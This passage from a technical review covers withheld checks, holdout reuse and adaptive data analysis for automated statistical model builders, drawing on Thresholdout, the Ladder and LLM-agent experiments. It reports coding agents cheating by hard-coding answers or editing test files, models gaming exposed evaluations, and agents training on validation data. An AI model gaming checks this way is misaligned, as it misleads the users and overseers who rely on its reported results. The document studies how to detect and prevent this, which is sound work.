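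2Φ(−1.96 / ρ)

ρ is the true standard deviation, across data sets, of the gap between the predicted and new values of T, divided by the standard deviation the model implies. A correct model has ρ = 1 and fails the check 5% of the time. Suppose a builder fits a Poisson model to the geometric counts with mean 2 and variance 6. The model has the correct mean but a variance of only 2, so ρ is √3 for a check on the mean, and the check rejects the model 26% of the time regardless of sample size. If a model implies too much variation, ρ is below 1 and the check rejects it less often than it rejects a correct model.

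To overcome this limit, Li and Huggins propose a divided check:

1. Divide the N observations into about N^0.49 parts. For 5,000 observations, that gives 64 parts of about 78.
2. Run a single split check on each part.
3. Test whether the resulting p-values are uniformly distributed.

The false-alarm rate is provably correct in large samples, at least for well-behaved models, if the number of parts grows more slowly than the square root of N. If the model is wrong in a way that makes the separate p-values non-uniform, the probability of rejection tends to 1.

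They tried all three checks on flight delays from New York in 2013, using a geometric model that underestimated long delays. The test statistic was the inverse of the average delay, which the fit matches automatically. The ordinary check never rejected the model. The single split check rejected it about half the time at every sample size from 500 to 5,000. As the sample size grew, the divided check soon rejected it every time.

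The divided check needs a lot of data, though. On 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882, with some extreme outliers, its p-values for five statistics were all 0.2 or higher, while the single split check gave a p-value of 0.000 for the standard deviation. Dividing the data into small parts also gives the prior more influence. When the prior poorly matched the true value, the divided check gave too many false alarms once the prior carried 1% of the information in each fit, compared with 10% for the single check.

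### Fresh data and the patched zeros

The choice of statistic still matters even when a check uses withheld data. For example, a script could have withheld 500 further counts from the builder that patched the zero-inflated Poisson model to fit the geometric counts.

| Withheld check | Typical value in the new data | Patched model's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 33.3% | 33.3% | Passes |
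| Variance | 6 | 3.6 | Fails |
| Number of counts of 8 or more | 20 | 3 | Fails |

The patched model matches both the average and the variation of the share of zeros exactly, so ρ is 1. The formula from Li and Huggins then gives a 5% chance that the check rejects the patched model, the same as for the true model. Fresh data can't reveal the model's fault through this check, however much is collected, because the share of zeros is not affected by the fault. Splitting the data would not help either, because the separate p-values are uniform.

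In a simulation by Li and Huggins, choosing a better test statistic improved detection more than using fresh data did. They fitted a Poisson model to counts that varied far more than a Poisson distribution allows. When the statistic was the mean, the ordinary check had almost no power, while the single split check, which uses fresh data, detected the fault about 90% of the time. When the statistic was the average squared count, even the ordinary check detected the fault almost every time in large samples.

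### New groups and later periods

When data come in groups, a random split puts some observations from every group in both the training data and the withheld data. Suppose a model of 50 library branches assumes that branch averages follow a bell curve, but a few branches are enormous. The model can still predict a withheld month at a known branch, because that branch's other months show how busy it is. Its predictions for a new branch depend only on the assumed bell curve, so it will almost never predict an enormous one. If the model is meant for new branches, the withheld data have to consist of whole branches.

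Li and Huggins simulated grouped data with eight observations per group. The model assumed normally distributed group means, but the true distribution was strongly skewed. When the model is fitted to four observations from a group, its estimate of that group's mean depends about 94% on those observations and only 6% on the other groups, so the assumed shape of the distribution across groups hardly affects it. Withholding whole groups therefore detected the fault more often than withholding observations within groups. When the fault was instead in the noise within groups, withholding observations within groups detected it more often.

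Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same limitation as a random split. When AgentBayes used it to score radon models, the scores mostly measured how well the models predicted new houses in counties already in the training data.

The period from which data are withheld can also change the result. Li and Huggins fitted a more flexible model to the flight delays, with effects for the month, the day of the week and the distance. When they withheld observations from throughout the year, the single split check gave a p-value of 0.626. When they withheld the later part of the year, the p-value was 0.000. Both results are valid. The model may be good enough to describe 2013, but it would be a mistake to forecast with it.

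### A regional breakdown that the agent never saw

All the models in those experiments came from statisticians. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes one of the few examples of a withheld statistic in an automated search. An agent running GPT-5.5 tried to improve the fire component of a world vegetation model, the part that predicts how much land burns. The agent optimized one global score. A separate monitor scored each serious candidate on groups of regions that the agent never saw, although the agent's instructions required it to make its own regional checks.

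| Candidate | Global score | Change in northern (boreal) forests |
|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The difference in the global score was within noise. The more aggressive formula lowered predicted burning in regions with few fires, where the old model predicted too much, but also in northern forests that do burn. The monitor's judge, a second copy of the same language model, rejected that formula and accepted the gentler one.

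Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as a single clear instance, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often. The judge used the withheld breakdown only to choose between two finished candidates and didn't need to tell the agent how to repair anything, which gives a builder much less opportunity to patch.

### New experiments as tests

A system that can run experiments doesn't have to set old data aside. The Model Discovery Agent chooses each new experiment to separate its current candidates. In its chemistry tasks, it has to find a formula for the speed of a reaction from seven inputs, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity. Its three initial observations vary only one of them. It then looks for the conditions χ at which the candidates disagree most:

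V(χ) = Σₘ p(m) · (μₘ(χ) − μ̄(χ))²

Here p(m) is the weight of candidate m, μₘ(χ) is its prediction, and μ̄(χ) is the weighted average prediction. Where V is large, some candidates must be badly wrong, so a measurement there tests them more severely than a randomly withheld data point would. Across twelve reactions, Murphy found that after 15 observations the prediction error was about a third as large with chosen conditions as with random ones.

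The general version of the algorithm scores a forecast of each new result before fitting that result. By default, it uses the median of this forecast's error and the errors on all the stored data to decide whether the language model should propose new formulas. Suppose the current model fits 14 earlier observations to within 5% and misses the new one by 300%. The median is still below 5%, so the language model proposes no new formulas. Murphy acknowledges that the median can delay the response to a single informative failure.

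The system also keeps no record of its past forecasts. Keeping one would take almost no effort and would provide valuable evidence, because each forecast came before its result. Most of the forecasts would come from earlier models, so the record would measure how well the search predicts in general, and only the latest entries would test the current model.

Murphy scored the final formulas on conditions that were not used in the search. With 25 observations, 78% of runs met the benchmark's accuracy threshold, compared with 16% for an earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab. The earlier system wrongly compared some candidates' training scores with others' validation scores, so it favored formulas with almost as many parameters as observations. When Murphy changed it to rank every candidate on the same validation data, its error with ten observations fell about ninefold.

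Passing a test on new conditions doesn't show that a formula is right. One of the Model Discovery Agent's formulas passed with an error of 0.033, under the limit of 0.05, although it multiplied the true law by three factors that don't belong in it. Murphy doesn't claim to recover the true mechanism, since different mechanisms can make nearly the same predictions.

### How a withheld check gets used up

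A withheld check is a fair test until the builder learns the result. If the critic reports that large counts are too rare, the builder can add a component for large counts, and the check becomes as weak as the one on zeros. Even if the critic reports only "fail", the builder can keep revising until a model passes by luck, much as it could rerun a sampler until the chains agree. A holdout therefore becomes less reliable the more it is reused.

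The simplest plan is a final check that the script runs once. Before the search starts, someone writes down which data and statistics the check will use, what counts as a failure, and what happens after one. The threshold has to allow for the number of statistics, so ten statistics tested at an overall level of 5% would each need a Bonferroni threshold of 0.5%. If the model fails, the report on it should include the failure. The builder may keep revising, but a later pass on the same check is no longer a fair test.

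Rotating the withheld data allows more than one fair test. The script withholds several batches and opens one after each round of revision. It tests the revised model on that batch, then adds the batch to the data for the next fit. Each batch gives one fair test, with less power than a single large batch would give. A script could rotate test statistics in the same way, for example by disclosing some of CriticAL's statistics in each round and keeping the rest for the end. Many of those statistics will overlap, so a patch for a disclosed statistic may also help the model pass a withheld one.

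Collecting new data is best where feasible, because it can supply both a fair test and a new condition. AUTO-PSYCH and the Model Discovery Agent can collect new data, but a builder working with old records from twelve hospitals can't.

### Hidden tests for coding agents

The closest measured analogue comes from coding agents, which write and test software. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agent works with visible tests that each cover one feature, but never sees a second set that combines those features. In the database task, the visible tests cover selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test can require all three in one query. The benchmark measures reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task) as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and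 hidden tests. That difference should be zero for a program that meets the specification.

An agent can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without having cheated, because an honestly written program can have a bug that only the hidden tests reach. *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which up to three tests per problem are visible, states that this result is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. Whether the builder cheated matters less to a user of statistical models, because a patched model is wrong either way.

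A language-model judge can sometimes detect cheating better than hidden tests can. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. Codex and Claude Code both cheated explicitly in some cases. A language-model judge was highly effective at recognizing the unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

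That result probably doesn't transfer to patched models. Hard-coded answers look wrong to anyone who reads the program, but a zero-inflation parameter looks like good statistical practice, so a judge that reads the code would have little to object to. Withheld checks should therefore matter more for model builders than they did in *EvilGenie*, though nobody has tested this prediction.

The comparison is also weaker because software tests have definite answers. A correct program passes all of them, but a correct statistical model still fails one check in twenty at the 5% level, and a wrong one can pass by luck. Measuring a builder's gap would therefore take many data sets. The idea of testing combinations does carry over from *SpecBench*. A builder that has matched the share of zeros and the average separately may still get the share of zeros wrong among older members, or the average wrong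 among new ones.

### Small data sets and undisclosed criticism

Small studies may not have enough data to withhold any. Suppose a script withholds 40 of the geometric counts and checks how many are 8 or more. If the patched model's parameters are known exactly, the check at the 5% level catches the fault about 47% of the time. With 200 withheld counts, that rises to about 95%. Withholding data also leaves the builder less to learn from, so its model may be worse.

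For small data sets, Li and Huggins recommend a single split that uses 50% or 70% of the data for the fit. After the check, the builder can refit the same program to all the data for the final estimates. With twelve hospitals, though, this split leaves only four to six for the check, so a pass would be very weak evidence for the program.

Withholding test statistics is the better option in such cases. The script can apply them to the full data set if they measure something the fitted parameters don't control. Checking the full data this way can be more powerful than splitting it. Li and Huggins simulated groups with twice the noise variance that the model assumed. With the average of the groups' 75th percentiles as the test statistic, the ordinary check on the full data was better at detecting the excess variance than any of the split checks.

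The other objection, which is valid, is that criticism can't improve a model if the builder never receives it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, diagnostic feedback led to far more successful repairs than a bare warning that something might be wrong. A builder that received no criticism would probably produce worse models, which would fail the withheld checks.

The builder can see most of the checks and revise as often as it likes, as long as a few stay hidden until it has finished. The builder won't repair faults that only the hidden checks reveal, so the user has to decide what to do about them. For example, a librarian who learns that the finished model underestimates heavy borrowing can still use it to predict total loans, but avoid using it to decide how many books one member may take home.

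## Limiting what the builder learns from withheld data

Many builders need some guidance from withheld data while they are still revising, which a single check after the search can't provide. But each answer they get reveals a little about the specific data points in the holdout, and later revisions can exploit those points. Researchers call this adaptive reuse and study it in a field called adaptive data analysis. The field's main remedy is to limit how much the answers reveal, so that a builder can tell whether it is making progress without learning much about the holdout.

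### How answers give the holdout away

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to score well on a holdout without building a model. Suppose the holdout has 200 yes-or-no labels set by coin flips, so every predictor has a true accuracy of 50%. A builder submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept guess agrees with the labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small agreements.

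| Random guesses submitted | Score of the best guess | Score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 61% |
| 500 | 61% | 81% |

Picking the best guess is ordinary selection, whose bias grows very slowly with the number of candidates. The vote's bias grows faster, roughly as √(k/n) for k guesses and n labels, because the vote uses earlier answers to construct a new submission.

Ordinary variable selection can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, using 10,000 data points for training and 10,000 for the holdout. Their analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout and 50% on fresh data.

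### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout. Each query to it is a function that gives every data point a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a classifier gets that point right and 0 if it doesn't.

1. The builder submits a query, and a script computes its average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. The script compares the gap between the two averages with a threshold, T, plus some random noise.
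3. If the gap is smaller, the script returns the training average. The builder learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the script returns the holdout average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the script stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single data point can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers then stay accurate even if the number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of the queries overfit. When they repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a version where 20 attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

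With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee requires about nine million holdout points for 50 queries, a budget of seven and a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. A statistician with 200 withheld points would also have to use looser settings, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

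### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where participants submit many models and only the best one counts. The organiser chooses a step size, η.

1. The builder submits a model, and a script computes its loss on the holdout.
2. If the loss beats the best so far by more than η, the script rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, stores it as the new best and returns it.
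3. Otherwise, the script returns the old best again.

If the builder sees a new score only when a revision lowers the best loss by at least η, it can't tell whether a failed revision nearly succeeded. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so the builder learns very little from most answers. For a suitable η, the error in the best score after k submissions is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of withheld examples.

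A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without one. It requires the new model to beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between their losses. They call this a heuristic because it corresponds to a significance level of about 15% and doesn't correct for repeated tests. It worked well against the voting attack on 4,000 labels, even though the same attack badly distorted a leaderboard that returned full scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

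Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, describe an attack on the Ladder that uses forward search. An automated builder could do something similar without intending an attack. Each improvement the Ladder reports identifies a variable that happens to fit the holdout, and adding these variables one after another can cause severe overfitting when the holdout is small. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest returning the average score over random resamples of the holdout instead of the actual score, which makes small lucky gains harder to find.

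Running several builders at once increases the amount of withheld data needed. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of data points the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Ten agents that query the same holdout separately and share what they learn would therefore need a holdout about ten times as large as one agent would.

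### The limit on adaptive questions

No computationally efficient method can keep a holdout reliable indefinitely. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider questions about what share of a population has some property. If an analyst fixes all the questions in advance, n data points can answer exponentially many of them accurately, but if each question can depend on earlier answers, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about n², which is roughly what existing methods achieve.

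In the proof by Hardt and Ullman, an analyst who knows the true distribution works out the hidden data points one by one from the answers, then asks a question for which those points are unrepresentative. The result assumes that standard cryptography is secure and that the data have many dimensions. The Ladder avoids the limit because it guarantees an accurate score only for the best model so far.

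For 200 data points, n² is 40,000. Ignoring constants, a builder that asks a few dozen questions is far below this limit. The more pressing problem is that 200 points are too few to answer even one question precisely. The proof also assumes a worst case, in which the analyst deliberately tries to overfit the holdout. This may be more plausible for language models than for people, since *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier models game an exposed evaluation without adversarial prompting.

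### Earlier evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet

Human researchers have reused holdouts heavily for years with less damage than the theory allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants saw their scores on a public part of the test set throughout, while a private part determined the final ranking. The two scores stayed close even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions, and any overfitting among the best submissions usually amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance.

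In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If researchers had mostly been fitting the old test images, later gains would have been smaller on the new sets. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder.

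The Kaggle competitions with large gaps matter more for statistical modelling than the rest. Apart from one with a faulty split, those scored on accuracy had very small test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. They studied only classification and leave open whether regression competitions overfit more.

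### Research agents on eight data sets

A possible explanation for the good record is that successful machine-learning strategies are simple. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, which can contain little information about the test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this explanation with agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026).

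The experiments used eight data sets, covering census and gene-expression tables, text sentiment, images, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, or five million tokens for language modelling. An agent called the explorer, running Claude Opus, revised a training script for up to several hundred rounds. After each round it saw the validation score but never the validation data. A further holdout set stayed hidden throughout, and scores on it stayed close to the validation scores for all eight data sets.

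The researchers then tested how much information the successful strategies contained:

1. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read the record of its work and summarised the strategy in at most 64 tokens, or in a separate test 32. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received the summary and the training data. It had no access to the explorer's code or to any validation score.
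3. A script compared the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

With a 32-token summary, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The count was the same with 64 tokens. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On the six data sets where the researchers tried a blank summary, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the improvement came from the short summaries.

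In another experiment, the explorer received a single bit after each attempt, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight data sets, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that saw full scores. The agents apparently gained little from knowing exactly how much a revision had helped. This is the most useful result for the designer of an automated builder, because withholding the scores did not hurt performance.

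### What one-bit feedback guarantees

One-bit feedback also allows a simple proof. Suppose the builder makes at most T attempts and the script stops it after K improvements. Once the training data and the builder's random choices are fixed, the answers determine everything it does. At the jth improvement, the record of answers contains exactly j positive ones. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other j − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 attempts. The number of possible records, and therefore of possible models, is

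N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

Each of these models would be the same whatever the validation data were. For one such model with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its average loss on n validation points is more than ε from its true average by 2·exp(−2nε²). Adding this up over all N_j models and setting the total to δ_j gives

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n) )

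With T = 50, K = 7 and 95% confidence split equally among the seven improvements, δ_j is 0.05/7. The margins, in percentage points, are:

| Improvement | Possible models | Margin with 5,000 points | Margin with 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 | 19.7 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 | 23.5 |

With 5,000 validation examples, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 85% would be certain enough to report. With 200, the final accuracy could be anywhere from about 61% to 100%. Adaptive reuse causes only part of this uncertainty, because the margin for 200 examples would still be about 14 percentage points if someone had fixed all 50 models in advance. A margin of one percentage point at the seventh improvement would require about 110,000 validation examples.

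Bertran, Roth and Wu use a sharper inequality for classification, which roughly halves the margin when accuracy is high. On their five classification data sets, it gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout were 0 to 1.9 points. The proof is valid only if the limits on attempts and improvements are fixed before the search, rather than chosen afterwards to suit the result.

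### Log scores have no upper limit

The proof needs a loss with a known range. Log scores don't have one, because the loss on a single observation grows without limit as the probability the model gives it approaches zero. For counts, a script could cap the loss at 9.2, the loss for an outcome with probability 1 in 10,000. But that would make every margin 9.2 times as large. At the seventh improvement, the margin would be 0.43 per data point with 5,000 points and 2.2 with 200, while AutoStan's largest real improvement was 0.84. The cap would also remove the extra penalty for calling a rare event impossible.

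SparseValidate, also from Dwork and colleagues, may suit model builders better because it answers only yes-or-no questions and works even when the loss is unbounded. The builder could ask whether a new program's log score beats the current best by more than a set number of standard errors. If the builder starts from a fixed program and can ask 20 questions but must stop after two positive answers, at most 210 different comparisons could arise. A Bonferroni correction for all 210 gives a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to self-improving agents, revealing only the decision on each proposed change and dividing the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions.

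With 200 points and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the per-point differences in log score, 3.5 standard errors is about 10 units. None of the structure that AutoStan invented improved the score by nearly that much, so this rule would probably have rejected all of it. It would also have rejected some correct revisions with small gains. The calculation relies on a normal approximation far in the tails, which is doubtful when a few outliers dominate the score.

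### When agents could read the validation data

Bertran, Roth and Wu also set out to make agents overfit. They gave explorers the validation examples and labels, and told them their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise validation accuracy. For five of the data sets they shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 examples to 200. They also added wrong labels to two of these five.

The agents responded by training on the validation data, some by mixing it into the training set and others by fine-tuning on it at the end. Of 102 new best scores, 38 were more than 10% better than the corresponding holdout score. The researchers then asked fresh agents to reproduce all 102 results from summaries of up to 128 tokens. They counted a reproduction as failed when the original agent's validation score was more than 5% better than the new agent's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted results and 6 of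 the other 64.

That is a very good result for detecting agents that train on the test data, but it is much weaker evidence about mild overfitting. At 90% accuracy, a 5% difference is 4.5 percentage points, so a score that was two or three points too high could pass. The experiment also changed the instructions and the access together, so it doesn't show whether agents with access but neutral instructions would have done the same.

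### Why the results may not carry over to Bayesian models

The agents that behaved well had at least 5,000 validation examples, while AutoStan's test sets had at most a few hundred points. Noisy validation often led *MLE-bench* agents to submit the wrong candidate. *Compiled Agency* (2026), in which coding agents wrote programs to play games, also provides some evidence of harm, since its validation results match what the theory predicts for reused holdouts.

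A more basic difficulty is that a wrong statistical model can have a very short description. "Zero-inflated Poisson" is enough for a fresh agent to rebuild the patched library model, and the rebuilt program would match the share of zeros just as well. AutoStan's bend at zero would also fit into a few words, and the reproducer's program would score well on the same test points on which the bend first scored well. Reproduction from a short prompt can therefore catch gains that depend on too many details to write down, but not a lucky choice among a handful of simple structures.

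The mathematics reflects this. For a summary of B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the bound on the reproducer's error is

√( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 20 percentage points for 5,000 validation observations and 98 for 200. Bertran, Roth and Wu acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as a plausible summary. Even so, the summary has to be short relative to the amount of data, and 32 tokens is long for 200 observations.

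One-bit feedback has a similar weakness. The version in the experiments reports any improvement, however small, and AutoStan already keeps a revision whenever its score improves, so hiding the numbers would not have stopped the agent from keeping the false structure it proposed. Requiring a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, would help only with structure that improves the score by luck. With enough data, the patched library model would predict much better than the plain Poisson, and all of these mechanisms would correctly report an improvement even though the group of members who never borrow doesn't exist.

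### Keeping the data out of reach

None of the guarantees hold if the builder can access the withheld data some other way. In the main experiments, Bertran, Roth and Wu kept validation files out of the agent's workspace and let it submit models only through an evaluation program. They removed the evaluation code from the separate directory where reproducers worked, so none of these restrictions depended on the agent obeying an instruction.

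A statistical builder needs stricter separation because its programs run as part of the evaluation. A program that receives the test responses, as AutoStan's does, could print them or write them to a file, which is another reason for the script to compute the score itself. Error messages and plots from the test set also count as answers. The script should count questions across the whole project, because a builder that restarts with a new holdout budget but keeps its old notes still has what it learned from earlier answers.

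File permissions can't prevent a language model from having memorised the validation data during pretraining. Bertran, Roth and Wu give two reasons to doubt that memorisation explains their results. The explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the summaries became very short. The researchers also banned pretrained image models on ImageNet, since those might have learned from the validation images. They accept that this doesn't rule out memorisation, and recommend using data collected after the language model's training ended.

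The risk is probably greater for standard examples in Bayesian statistics. The eight schools data appear in textbooks and software manuals alongside the recommended model. Hiding two of the schools from a language model trained on those pages would test very little. General knowledge from pretraining, such as how radon enters a house, is legitimate and often the reason to use a language model. To separate that knowledge from memorized answers, an evaluator can use new measurements or simulate data from a process that has never been published.
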